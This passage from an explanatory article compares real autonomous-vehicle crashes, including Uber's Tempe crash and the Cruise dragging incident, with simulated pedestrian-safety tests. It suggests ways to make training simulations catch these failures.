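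Uber's test cars were also involved in 37 other crashes and incidents in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor rear-end collisions, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A company whose cars have many minor collisions and no serious ones has an obvious incentive to make them brake less readily. The Tempe crash shows how dangerous that can be. Better detection reduces both kinds of collision, whereas suppressing braking reduces the common minor ones but increases the risk of a rare fatal one.

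### Which failures would simulated tests have caught?

The simulated studies cover some of these events well and others not at all.

| Event | Closest simulated test | What the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Aryan and colleagues' jaywalkers | The car never mistakes a person for a vehicle or a bicycle |
| San Francisco, Cruise | None | A second car throws a person into the road, and the car has to act after the impact |
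| Santa Monica | Luo and colleagues' and Chen and colleagues' hidden pedestrians | Signs such as school hours, other children and a crossing guard |
| School buses | Fu and colleagues' traffic rules | A duty to stop when no pedestrian is visible |
| Denver | None that reports harm to the driver behind | A human follows too closely while the car yields |

The Santa Monica case is the closest match to what is now a standard simulated test, in which a pedestrian emerges from behind a vehicle. A policy that approached at full speed would fail that test. But a policy trained to slow beside one parked van may not slow beside a line of waiting traffic, or account for pedestrians being much more likely to emerge at drop-off time.

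The failure in Tempe would have been harder to catch, because most of the policies described earlier are given correct labels for pedestrians, and even the errors that Mokhtari and Wagner added to their car's information never label a person as a vehicle. Testers could easily add that failure by changing an object's label at random and deleting its history each time the label changes. A policy with its own memory might learn to keep braking for something crossing the road, whatever its label.

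The Cruise dragging points to a gap in how researchers set up training. In most of these simulations a collision ends the episode, so the policy is never rewarded or penalized for what it does next and can't learn to stay still when a person is under the car. Researchers could let the episode continue for another 30 seconds and penalize any movement until the car has established where the person is.
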